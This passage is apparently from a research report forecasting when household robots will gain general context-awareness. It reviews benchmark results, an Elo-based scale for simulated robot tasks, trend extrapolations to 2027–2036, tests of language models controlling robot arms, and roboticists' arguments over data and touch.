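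It is hard to tell how new these tasks were. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two training recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, as well as some related data from another robot. Ai and colleagues admit that the data may contain related skills under other labels, and argue that this kind of generalization consists of recombining familiar parts. That is a reasonable argument, since a person using an air fryer for the first time has also opened drawers and turned dials before. But the developers chose the tasks behind the 60–80% figure. A better estimate would come from tasks that outsiders chose after training had finished and did not disclose to the company.

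π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry data, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, managed 80.6%. This is not a comparison with folding by hand, which almost any adult could do nearly every time. It shows that the model adapted to an awkward machine about as well as skilled operators did at their first attempts.

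The company Generalist has tried teaching robots by example. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes how a person performs a task lasting 3 to 12 seconds once, using a simple hand-held gripper, and the GEN-1.5 model then attempts it with the objects in new positions. In one test, a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush was given a banana instead and swept with it. When researchers replaced the banana with a dustpan, the robot used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan, then tipped them into the bowl. This response is impressive because copying the sweeping movement would not have been enough. But Generalist compares showing the model a task to reminding it of something it can almost do already, and the blocks were on a table rather than scattered around someone's home.

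Companies that want dependable robots still expect to train them for the job. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced a service that lets developers adapt its latest models with their own data. The company says its models greatly reduce the data needed for a new task or place, but it does not claim they need none.

### Small changes that cause failures

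Some researchers start with a task a model has nearly mastered and change one thing at a time to find out what the model was relying on. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues did this with LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which small movements of the objects had reduced two models' scores to 0%. They varied seven things: the positions of objects, the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the amount of noise in the image.

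Changes to the camera angle and starting position reduced success the most. Even modest changes cut it from about 95% to below 30%. A person picking up a cup would hardly notice the difference if they moved their head slightly to one side. The models had apparently learned which movements went with a particular image, rather than where the cup was.

Rewording the instructions did surprisingly little harm because, as further experiments showed, the models often ignored them. If a robot always does the same thing in a given training scene, it can score well without using the instructions. Ai and colleagues describe the same problem in their own data. In training, their robots had put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so they tested for the problem by asking for the opposite. Earlier models struggled to follow these instructions, while π0.7 did much better.

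LIBERO-Plus is consistent with the results from new homes, because the models it tested were trained on narrow sets of demonstrations, whereas π0.5 and Helix 2.5 had much more varied training. It shows that a score of 95% in familiar scenes is almost no evidence of how well a model will do in unfamiliar ones. To interpret such a score, a forecaster needs to know how much the test scenes differed from those in training.

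Variety also seems to matter within a large data set. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, performance on new short tasks fell substantially, and much more than when they removed a random fifth.

### Comparing policies across laboratories

Figure and Physical Intelligence used different robots, chores and scoring rules, so their success rates can't show which model is better. Testing every model in one laboratory would make the comparison fairer, but only for that laboratory's rooms and objects.

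Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues offer another solution in *RoboArena* (2025). Seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm, and evaluators at each chose their own scenes and tasks. The evaluators ran two policies on the same task, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The researchers combined more than 600 of these comparisons into a ranking of seven policies, much as chess federations rate players who have not all played each other.

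Developers would find it hard to prepare for the test because nobody decides the tasks in advance. The blind comparison also matters because Pertsch worked on the π models, and versions of them were among the policies tested. But a ranking doesn't show how close the best policy is to a person, and the top policy of seven could still fail at most of the tasks. RoboArena's robots were arms fixed in place, so the evaluators could not test whether a policy could find its way around a house.

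Rankings may not carry over to other robots either. In a 2026 evaluation at more than a hundred sites, the policies' rankings on one type of robot agreed only weakly with their rankings on another. If a policy's success depends that much on the robot's body, forecasters need to specify which robot they mean. A result with a two-armed wheeled robot might not hold for a humanoid, even in the same kitchen.

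### Hazards and people's intentions

None of the home tests described here required a robot to judge what a person wanted beyond the instruction. Figure's rule about safety interventions penalized dangerous behavior, but the chores were picking up toys, folding towels and making beds, which involve few hazards. No test checked how a robot would respond to a hot pan left on the stove.

In the reversed task for π0.7, a robot passed by following an instruction to put dishes in the rubbish. This is a sensible way to test whether a model follows instructions, but a helpful person would have asked whether the speaker had mixed up the two containers. General context-awareness requires a robot both to follow unusual instructions and to recognize when one is probably a mistake, and a robot could improve at the first without improving at the second.

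Most tests of whether robots recognize hazards use tabletop robots, simulations or written questions. The 91 hazardous household scenes mentioned earlier were for tabletop robots. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, from 2025, tests AI models with questions about undesirable situations, many of them based on hospital injury reports. These reports are a good source because they cover real accidents rather than ones a researcher thinks of. However, a robot doing housework would have to notice a danger unprompted, which is harder than answering a question about it.

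Research on inferring people's intentions has relied mainly on simulated homes. In *Watch-And-Help* (2020), Puig and colleagues had a program watch a simulated person do a household task once, infer the goal, and then help that person reach it in a different home. The simulated person had a definite goal from a fixed set and pursued it fairly directly, whereas real people change their minds or leave a meal for ten minutes and then come back to it.

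*PARTNR* (2024), by researchers at Meta, paired language models with real people to do chores in simulated houses. The pairs needed about 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together and slightly more than one person working alone, so on average the AI partner was a small hindrance. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, and a current one would probably do much better. But the result shows why a test needs to include a person, since a model that can do every chore on its own may still get in someone's way.

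The lack of tests with real robots has practical causes. Researchers can't safely test how an experimental robot behaves around a three-year-old and a pan of hot oil. They could use a child-sized dummy and a pan of coloured water, but a dummy does not run towards the stove without warning, as a child might. Scoring is also difficult, because sensible people disagree about when a plate is finished with, while they can easily agree on whether a toy is in a basket.

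Pairs of scenes could solve much of the scoring problem. Researchers would tell the robot to clear the table in two versions of the same kitchen. In one, the half-eaten meal is steaming and the chair is pushed back. In the other, the food has dried onto the plate and a used napkin lies on top. The researchers would first show the scenes to a few dozen people and keep only the pairs where nearly everyone agreed that the robot should leave the first plate and clear the second. A robot that always cleared the table, or always left it, would get half the answers right, so only a higher score would be evidence of judgment. The test would need no child, no hot oil and no unusual skill with objects, and a company that can rent 30 homes could easily afford it.

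## Forecasts from benchmark trends

Benchmarks let forecasters measure how fast robots are improving and extend the trend, instead of asking people what they expect. On simulated tabletop tasks, the best policies have improved about ten times as fast since June 2026 as before. If that pace continues, they will score at least 50% on nearly every task of the hardest current benchmark by about September 2027. Slower rates are also defensible and would delay this until 2029 or later. Meanwhile, general language models have begun to control robot arms directly, and some now beat policies trained on robot data. These forecasts cover only scores on tabletop tasks, and a household robot would need to do much better than 50%.

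### One scale for four benchmarks

A benchmark is of little use for comparing systems when they all score close to 100%, which is called saturation, or when they all score close to zero. Researchers replace robot benchmarks every year or so, which makes it hard to tell whether a system from 2026 is slightly or vastly better than one from 2023.

*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) puts four simulated benchmarks on a single scale: LIBERO and SimplerEnv, which use one robot arm, and RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo, which use two. The data cover 44 policies released between December 2022 and October 2026, with 395,092 trials on 212 test cases. About three-quarters of the trials come from public leaderboards.

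The scale is the Elo scale from chess, with tasks taking the place of opponents. Each policy gets a rating for capability and each task a rating for difficulty. The expected score P on a task is then:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability)/400))

A policy whose capability equals the task's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Beyond that, only the gap between the two ratings matters.

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
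|---|---|
| −400 | 9% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 120 | 67% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

Every 120 rating points doubles the odds of success. The best policy in the study, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite from X Square Robot, is rated 2078, and Google's RT-1, from 2022, is rated 1578. The 500-point gap multiplies the odds by about 18, so on a task where RT-1 would score 50%, the newer policy would score about 95%.

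Scores are slightly higher than success rates because three of the four benchmarks give partial credit for unfinished tasks. Across all RoboDojo trials, policies succeeded 10.2% of the time but had an average score of 14.3%.

The benchmarks share no tasks, so the scale depends on policies tested on more than one benchmark. If a policy scores 50% on one benchmark and almost nothing on another, the second is harder, and the size of the drop shows by how much. Yang and colleagues had 25 such policies and fitted all the ratings together, choosing the set that best explained all the results. The full model also allows for policies that do unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark, since developers often fine-tune for one.

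### Predicting hidden results

To test the scale, Yang and colleagues hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on the others. Over 61 such tests, the predicted average score was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points when they guessed that the policy would do as well as the other policies on the same tasks.

The scale's predictions are less accurate between one-armed and two-armed robots. Predictions for RoboTwin 2.0 from LIBERO alone were off by 12.9 points, worse than guessing the average. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 97% on LIBERO, compared with a predicted 58%, because its developers had tuned it for that benchmark.

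This weakness affects the oldest part of the trend. RT-1's rating is probably too high, because it comes only from SimplerEnv, which recreates the kind of robot RT-1 was trained on. The scale places RT-1 more than 100 points above π0, which came out almost two years later, and it is hard to believe that RT-1 is more capable in general. If its rating is too high, robots improved faster between 2022 and early 2026 than the scale suggests.

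### How fast policies have improved

A line fitted to the ratings of all 44 policies rises by 171 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 116 to 238. At that pace, a typical policy would score about 73% on a task where a typical policy scored 50% a year earlier. The highest rating achieved by any policy rose by only about 70 points a year until June 2026, and has since risen by about 730 points a year.

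The acceleration also appears in the raw scores, so it is not an artifact of the statistical model. In the randomized scenes of RoboTwin 2.0, the best average score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. On RoboDojo, the best score doubled from 21% to 42% within four months.

But the figure of 730 is based on eight record-setting policies released in about four months. Yang and colleagues also chose the date of the change by trying ten possible dates and keeping the one that best fitted the data. Teams tend to make quick gains on a new benchmark while they learn how to train for it, and RoboDojo came out in July. However, straight lines fitted to the policies available at three earlier dates underestimated later policies by 106 to 162 points on average.

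A second index, published in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by the robot-testing company Playground, also shows a sharp acceleration. The top system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September. Playground credits general language models for most of the recent jump and says specialized robot models are still on the slower trend. In Yang and colleagues' ratings, however, seven of the eight best policies are specialized robot models, most of which came out in September and October. The two indexes use different benchmarks, and Playground's includes newer language models. Both show the best scores rising unusually fast, but they don't establish whether one kind of system or several is responsible.

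### When RoboDojo would saturate

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the hardest of the four benchmarks. It has 42 simulated tasks for two robot arms at a table, such as stacking blocks, inserting tubes and packing away a laptop. Twelve of the tasks also have a randomized version, with new objects, lighting and backgrounds and up to 25 pieces of clutter, for a total of 54 test cases.

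Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best policy has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of its tasks. Earlier benchmarks that were hard at release took 7 to 21 months to saturate. By October, RoboDojo's best policy had reached the 50% level on 44% of the tasks. A policy with no special advantage on RoboDojo would need a rating of 2758 to saturate it, 680 points above today's best. At 730 points a year, that gain would take a little over eleven months.

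Extending a different stretch of the trend moves the forecast date by years. The author calculated the last row of the table by extending the trend line beyond RoboDojo's median task, where Yang and colleagues stop.

| What the forecast extends | RoboDojo saturates |
|---|---|
| Best results on RoboDojo itself, since July 2026 | June 2027 |
| Record rating, since June 2026 (the main forecast) | September 2027 |
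| Record rating, over the last six months | February 2028 |
| Record rating, over the last twelve months | January 2029 |
| Pace on RoboTwin's randomized scenes in their first 16 months | 2029 |
| Straight line through every record since 2022 | About 2033 |

The confidence interval for the main forecast runs from April 2027 to January 2028. It covers uncertainty about the ratings and the pace, but not about whether the pace since June will last, which is the main doubt. Yang and colleagues call these extrapolations naive. Their advantage over most forecasts about robots is that anyone will be able to check them within a year or so.

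### Open-ended tasks and changed scenes

RoboDojo's tasks fall into five categories. The table gives scores out of 100 for three expert teleoperators, DM0.5 (the top-ranked trained policy in September 2026), and OpenAI's general language model GPT-6 Astra.

| Category | Example | People | DM0.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Do a practised task in a changed scene | 90 | 16 | 33 |
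| Precision | Insert tubes into narrow holes | 68 | 25 | 13 |
| Long-horizon | Sort several objects into their places | 84 | 34 | 21 |
| Memory | Repeat the order in which another arm sorted objects | 75 | 48 | 43 |
| Open | Pick up whichever object the instruction names | 85 | 2 | 34 |

Open-ended tasks are by far the hardest category for trained policies, though they are among the easier ones for people, who find precision tasks hardest. Their median difficulty for policies is 2782 points, and the best policy's level is below the difficulty of seven of the eight tasks. This is partly because Chen and colleagues deliberately kept these tasks out of the training data, although the data does include the skills they need, such as grasping. The policies have learned to grasp, but they often cannot apply the skill to a goal they have not practised. The category is therefore the closest on this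 scale to a test of transfer, and so the most relevant to general context-awareness.

Randomizing the scene also makes tasks much harder. In all 69 cases where Yang and colleagues could compare a task with and without randomization, the randomized version was more difficult. The median increase in difficulty was 256 points on RoboDojo, enough to cut a 50% score to 19%, and 424 points on RoboTwin 2.0, enough to cut it to 8%.

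### A worked extrapolation

The formula can turn these ratings into dates. The following is the author's own arithmetic, not a forecast by Yang and colleagues.

1. The best fitted policy has a rating of 2078, and the median open-ended task has a difficulty of 2782. The gap is 704 points.
2. The expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(704/400)), or about 2%.
3. To reach 50%, the best policy has to gain all 704 points.
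4. That takes about 1 year at 730 points a year, 4 years at 171, and 10 years at 70.

Counting from October 2026, the best policy would get half marks on a typical open-ended task in late 2027, late 2030 or late 2036. The three dates use the same data and formula and differ only in the pace of improvement. The 2030 date uses the average policy's pace, so it is a compromise rather than a measured trend for the best policy.

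The starting point matters much less. WALL-OSS-1.0-lite has a level of 2195 on RoboDojo, which is better than expected from its general rating. Starting the forecast from that level raises the expected score to about 3% and shortens the wait by two months at the fastest pace and by less than two years at the slowest.

A bigger problem is that a single rating cannot describe a policy with unusual strengths. GPT-6 Astra's general rating is 1953, lower than that of WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, so the formula predicts a score below 1% on the median open-ended task, but it averaged 34% across the eight open-ended tasks. The dates above are therefore best read as forecasts for policies trained on robot data, and language models may reach the same performance sooner.

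### Language models as robot policies

In July 2026, language models were still poor at controlling robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on simulated and real robots. On LIBERO, a benchmark that trained policies had nearly mastered, none fully completed more than 5.5% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and within about a week an OpenAI employee had it painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm (Williams, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026).

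*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with 40 trained policies on RoboDojo. Astra receives three camera images, the position of each gripper and the instruction, and replies with a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary geometry software works out the joint movements, the arms move, and Astra gets new images. It has up to 100 turns. Nobody trained Astra on the tasks, and no learned robot policy converts its replies into movement.

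Astra came first, fully succeeding in 22.5% of trials, against 19.3% for DM0.5. GPT-5.5, released five months before Astra, fully succeeded in 0.9% in the same setup. Unlike the trained policies, Astra had the advantage of a written description of each task and how RoboDojo scores it.

Its failures were mostly physical. In a tile game, it picked the right tile to match its opponent's play but never completed the task in 50 trials. It built a tower of blocks in only 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best trained policy, and in one case knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. But it arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while no trained policy reached 5%.

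Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in the three language models they fitted. The models scored 12 percentage points higher than their overall ratings predicted on open-ended tasks and 4 higher on memory, but 7 lower on precision and 9 lower on long-horizon tasks. For the other policies, these differences were below one point. Three models on one benchmark are a small sample, and Astra probably accounts for much of the result, but the direction makes sense. The text used to train a language model covers far more goals than any robot has practised, but training on it does little to teach physical skills such as how hard to squeeze a tube.

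The weakness in precision may already be shrinking. Playground reports no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, followed by a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds in three months. It finds that the newest models control robots much better than their coding ability predicts. It suggests that AI companies have started training them for robotics, though its data cannot show this.

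Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, did much better than Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a RoboDojo score of 65%, up from 28% for Fable 5.1. The best policy in Yang and colleagues' fit scored 42%. They left Fable 5.2 out of the fit because Anthropic had not published its results for each task. Without those results, it is unclear how much of the gain came from open-ended tasks.

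Using the published spread of RoboDojo's difficulties, the author roughly estimates that an average of 65% corresponds to a level of about 2400. That is some 200 points above WALL-OSS-1.0-lite's level on the benchmark. At the fast pace, a gap that size would take more than three months to close, but the two systems came out less than three weeks apart. One model proves little about a trend, but this result makes a forecast of September 2027 look less extreme.

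Fable 5.2 is also within 16 points of the expert teleoperators, who averaged 80%. This comparison overstates how close it is to people, because the experts controlled simulated arms through virtual-reality equipment. When expert teleoperators controlled real arms on RoboDojo's real-world tasks, they succeeded every time.

### Real arms and a doubling time

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on real hardware. The models controlled a pair of robot arms in six RoboDojo tasks: stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring toy fruit, and standing up bottles. Some models ran at several settings, and each setting got 20 trials per task. Each trial allowed at most 40 actions, and safety software limited how far an arm could move in one action.

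Models earned partial credit. In the safe task, for example, they earned 25% for each of three objects put inside and the last 25% for closing the lid. The strongest models averaged 45–48%, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. They usually got partway through a task and rarely finished it.

The way the models failed gives some support to forecasts of an early date. They rarely got stuck, and they could usually work out what to do next and how to recover from a failed grasp. The stronger models learned to check whether they were holding a thin-walled bowl by trying to lift it, since the gripper gave the same reading with or without the bowl. These models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, compared with at most 25% for the weaker ones. Many trials ended because the model ran out of actions. Others ended in an irreversible accident, such as when a model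 squeezed the curved lid of a pen and shot it out of reach.

More time would improve performance. Leet and colleagues describe an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which Astra could write its own control programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight setups, but this took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Between July and October 2026, the record score in Leet and colleagues' test doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 60 days. This trend cannot be extrapolated far because a score cannot exceed 100%. One more doubling would raise the record from 48% to about 96%, and a second would raise it to 192%. If extended, the trend would pass 100% about eight weeks after Gemini 4 Argon's release in October, before the end of 2026.

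Under the Elo formula, the doubling has to slow down even before scores reach the ceiling. By the author's arithmetic, going from 12% to 24% on a task takes about 150 Elo points, going from 24% to 48% takes about 190, and going from 48% to 96% takes about 570. If models kept gaining 190 points every 54 days, they would need more than five months to go from 48% to 96%, instead of eight weeks. This estimate also assumes that all six tasks improve together. In 180 trials of the bottle task, models stood one bottle upright six times and never both. If they kept scoring almost nothing on that task, perfect scores on the other five would bring the average to only about 83%.

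Speed and cost have also improved. In less than two months, the best rate rose from 12 completed steps an hour to 54, and the lowest cost per step fell from $2.36 to $0.38. Astra at its fastest setting had the best rate, at 1.1 minutes per step, but cost $4.51 per step. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest cost but took more than four minutes per step. If clearing a kitchen took 30 steps like these, Astra would take about half an hour and cost $135, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would take about two hours and cost $11. Tau, which has a person operate each robot, charges $30 an hour.

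### From a table to a home

All four benchmarks on the Elo scale are simulated, and nobody has measured how well progress on them carries over to real robots. Chen and colleagues also ran 18 tasks on real arms, but these differ from the simulated tasks, so the two sets of scores cannot be used to measure how much performance drops outside simulation. The best of the ten trained policies they tested fully succeeded in 13% of real trials.

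π0.5 ranked first of the ten policies both in simulation and on real arms. But InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on real arms, and X-VLA fell from second to fifth. The rank correlation between the two settings, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This suggests that simulated scores are useful evidence about performance on real arms, but a policy that sets a record in simulation might not set one in a laboratory.

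Playground bases its forecast on tests with real robots. On the hardest tasks of a real-world version of RoboDojo, the top language model finishes about one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground projects that in a year the top model would finish nine in ten if progress continues at its pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the last two years. Playground sells evaluations of robot models and benefits from interest in them, though it publishes the slower projection too.

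None of these tests requires a robot to move around a home or work near people. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) presents a benchmark that comes closer, in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The benchmark came out in late November, so there is no trend in its scores to extend yet.

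Tests like this are rare partly because of cost. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, whose author once ran a competition for mobile robots, explains that organizers need either large-scale simulation or real hardware. They also have to choose tasks hard enough to be interesting but easy enough for entrants to make progress. A benchmark in real homes with people in them would be the most useful for forecasting general context-awareness, but also the most expensive and the hardest to repeat.

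If an unfamiliar home lowered a robot's score by 424 points, as randomized scenes did on RoboTwin 2.0, making up the loss would take seven months at the fastest pace and six years at the slowest. The drop may be smaller for robots with varied training, which lost little or nothing in the unseen homes. By contrast, only 100 of the 3,500 examples that RoboDojo's policies train on have randomized scenes. Changed scenes may therefore become less of an obstacle as data sets grow, even if record scores rise more slowly.

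The benchmark trend gives almost no basis for forecasting when robots will be able to judge people's needs. RoboDojo's open-ended tasks test whether a robot can follow an unfamiliar instruction, and a robot could score 100% on all of them without having to notice, for example, that someone was coming back for their lunch.

### From half marks to dependable work

A policy that saturates RoboDojo may still fail about half of its attempts at the harder tasks. The table extends the worked example to higher standards for the median open-ended task, counting from October 2026. The figures are again the author's own arithmetic.

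| Expected score | Points to gain | At 730 a year | At 171 a year | At 70 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 704 | Late 2027 | Late 2030 | Late 2036 |
| 99% | 1,502 | Late 2028 | 2035 | 2048 |
| 99.9% | 1,904 | 2029 | 2037 | 2054 |

On this scale, a forecast that stops at 50% covers slightly less than half of the improvement needed to go from 2% to 99%.

There is also little evidence for the formula in the upper rows. LIBERO is the only one of the four benchmarks on which any policy has reached an expected score of 90% on 90% of the tasks. That took 21 months from its release, compared with at most 12 months for the 50% level. The tests with moved objects and cameras showed that a policy with a near-perfect score on LIBERO could still be unreliable.

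The formula also doesn't account for rare situations, which cause a growing share of a robot's failures as it improves. For example, a policy that has never shot a pen lid across the room will not necessarily learn how to avoid doing so.

The Elo ratings also treat all failures alike, so a trial in which a robot breaks its own arm counts the same as one in which it fails to pick up a block. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms as well, but stopped after it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged the hardware, though nobody was hurt. They judged that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

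## Arguments for early and late dates

Roboticists who know the same results disagree by twenty years or more about when capable home robots will arrive. Those who expect them soon argue that general AI models already understand homes fairly well, and that robots can collect the experience they lack as they work. Those who expect them late point to robots' lack of data and sense of touch, their poor models of the physical world and their low reliability. The best-known argument for late dates, a 100,000-year shortage of robot data, is one of the weakest, and the argument from reliability is much stronger.

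### Three roboticists and their dates

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded Physical Intelligence, has given one of the earliest dates of any leading researcher. In September 2025 Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, asked him when a robot would run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine's median estimate was five years, or 2030. In the job he described, the owner tells the robot once that dinner is at six and that the laundry must be ready on Saturdays. The robot then works for six months or a year, checking in every Monday about the shopping. It could hardly do that without general context-awareness.

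Levine's estimate of five years is less firm than it looks. He first said only that single-digit years were reasonable if researchers were "a bit lucky" and everything went to plan. He settled on five after Patel asked whether he meant between five and ten. Because the estimate depends on luck, it is closer to an optimistic case than to a median.

In *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’*, Shao (2026) reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics thinks robots are 20 to 30 years away from doing home chores, or between 2046 and 2056. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Ken Goldberg says that humanoid surgeons and butlers will not arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years", which means late 2035 at the earliest.

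Each date suits the business of the person who forecast it. Physical Intelligence raises money to build general robot models, Agility sells humanoids to warehouses, and Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes machines that sort packages.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, makes an argument that other roboticists often repeat:

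1. Language models became capable by training on text and images that would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view.
2. A general-purpose robot needs a similar amount of data that pairs what a robot sees with how it moves.
3. The largest such data set reported by August 2025 held about one year of data.
4. Companies collect about one year of data per year.
5. At that rate, a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away.

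Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually and does not believe the conclusion. He uses the figure to argue that companies should first put simpler robots to commercial use.

The first premise, which he takes from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, is about right. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Reading them nonstop at 240 words a minute would take about 89,000 years. The third premise is also about right, since the 10,000 hours of robot data used to train π0 come to 1.1 years.

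The fourth premise was out of date almost at once. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that one company, Scale AI, had collected more than 100,000 hours (about 11 years) of robot data in 2025. The table shows when the total would reach 100,000 years, using Scale AI's figure as an underestimate of all the robot data collected worldwide in 2025.

| Yearly growth in collection | Total reaches 100,000 years |
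|---|---|
| None | About the year 10,800 |
| Doubles | 2038 |
| Triples | 2033 |
| Grows tenfold | 2029 |

Companies could also buy the data. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, which would cost about $26 billion at the $30 an hour that Tau charges for a robot with its operator. According to *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a single year's investment was almost half that amount. Tau's price probably doesn't cover its costs, so the data would cost more than this, but the largest technology companies could still afford it. A hundred thousand full-time operators could do the work in under five years.

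The second premise matters most, and nobody knows whether it is true. Levine told Patel that robot data sets were 10 to 100 times smaller than those used to train models on images and text. Goldberg's gap is at least a thousand times larger than that. The two men count data differently, and there is no agreed way to convert between words and robot data. An hour of reading supplies about 14,000 words, most of them informative, while an hour of towel folding supplies an enormous number of camera images and joint positions, each nearly the same as the one before.

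Children learn from far less data, which suggests that a robot might too. An eight-year-old can tidy a room after being awake for about 40,000 hours, less than half the number of hours Scale AI collected in a year. But a child also starts with an evolved brain and a sense of touch, so this shows only that not every kind of learner needs 100,000 years of data.

The variety of the data matters as well as the quantity. Ambi's machines have collected 22 years of data, far more than the largest data set in Goldberg's third premise, but all of it comes from handling packages. The data gap is good evidence that robots in 2025 had little experience, but it is very weak evidence for any particular date, and Goldberg's estimate of more than ten years does not follow from it.

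### Working robots, simulation and human video

Levine's main answer to the shortage of training data is that useful robots will collect their own. Once a robot does a job that people want done, it gains experience from each day's work. He thinks robots can learn from mistakes more easily than chatbots can. A badly folded shirt, for example, is easy to notice and fold again, and people nearby have a reason to correct the robot. Researchers on π0.5 found that they could improve the model just by standing next to the robot and telling it what to do at each step.

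Goldberg agrees with much of this, and cites Waymo and Ambi as companies whose machines already learn from their work. Patel objected that language models have not learned every job even though millions of people use them. Levine replied that companies do study how people use their models and retrain the models, with staff directing the process.

Waymo's record supports arguments for both early and late dates. Its cars have become very safe in ordinary traffic, but years of paid driving did not prepare them for closed freeway lanes. Robots get the most practice at tasks they already do. Robots that fold towels could work for decades without encountering a toddler, so a company that wants robots with general context-awareness has to put them in family homes while they are still bad at housework.

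Simulation could supply experience more easily. It works well for walking and flying, as Goldberg accepts. ZURB's *robots got a base model and a ticker symbol* describes a model that trained on millions of hours of video-game data and then on eight minutes of real robot data. The model guided a four-legged robot through a room with people walking by, but the robot did not have to pick anything up. What happens when a gripper touches an object depends on friction and slight bending, which simulators get wrong, and Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

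Levine adds that a robot can learn from simulation only what the simulation's makers, or the model generating it, had already learned about the world. He expects simulated practice to become more useful once models are well grounded in real data. His colleagues also describe the need for real data in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, saying that the internet has no free supply of robot actions, so their company has to create its own.

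Goldberg is more clearly wrong about video of people. He estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of it, but argues that it is unreliable for training robots because software cannot recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. A year later, pretraining on recordings of people made Figure's Helix 2.5 several times as likely to finish its chores in unfamiliar homes. Figure's recordings may be much easier to learn from than YouTube clips, but the result still suggests that a robot can learn a good deal from human behavior without an exact record of finger movements.

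### Whether cameras can replace touch

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that more video would not help because it leaves out touch, which is essential. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

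Brooks also explains that learning from raw data worked for speech, pictures and text because engineers had first put the data into a form that kept what people need. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice a listener must hear. Nobody has a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch. He concludes that robots trained on video of human hands will not learn dexterity.

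Several people who build robots agree with part of this. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, says that video and demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind says that current models basically learn to move between poses, and that her team has been surprised by how much they can do this way.

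The best reply is that Physical Intelligence's robots completed most of Holson's challenges with only cameras and simple grippers. Most tasks took less than nine hours of new data, according to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson admitting that he had expected using a key and turning a sock inside out to need many-fingered hands. The robots succeeded only about half the time, so Brooks could fairly answer that they had not mastered the tasks.

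Brooks's own evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, so the experiment mainly shows a loss of speed. Yet when a reader asked whether a robot working at a third of human speed might still be useful, Brooks answered that he was not arguing about speed, because current methods would never learn the tasks at all. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT argues more narrowly in Quanta Magazine that force control matters for working at human speed, which fits the evidence better. His example is pushing a chair with a car, which a careful driver can do by going slowly.

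Brooks also limits his claim to robots that learn from ordinary cameras. He does not object to other sensors, and many newer robots can measure force from the electric current their motors draw. His argument therefore allows for a slow robot that tidies and folds within a few years. It is a much stronger argument against early dates for physical care. At the Fortune event that Shao covered, Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said he wants a robot to help his 85-year-old father into bed. A robot doing that needs to feel when it is gripping too hard.

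### Models of the physical world

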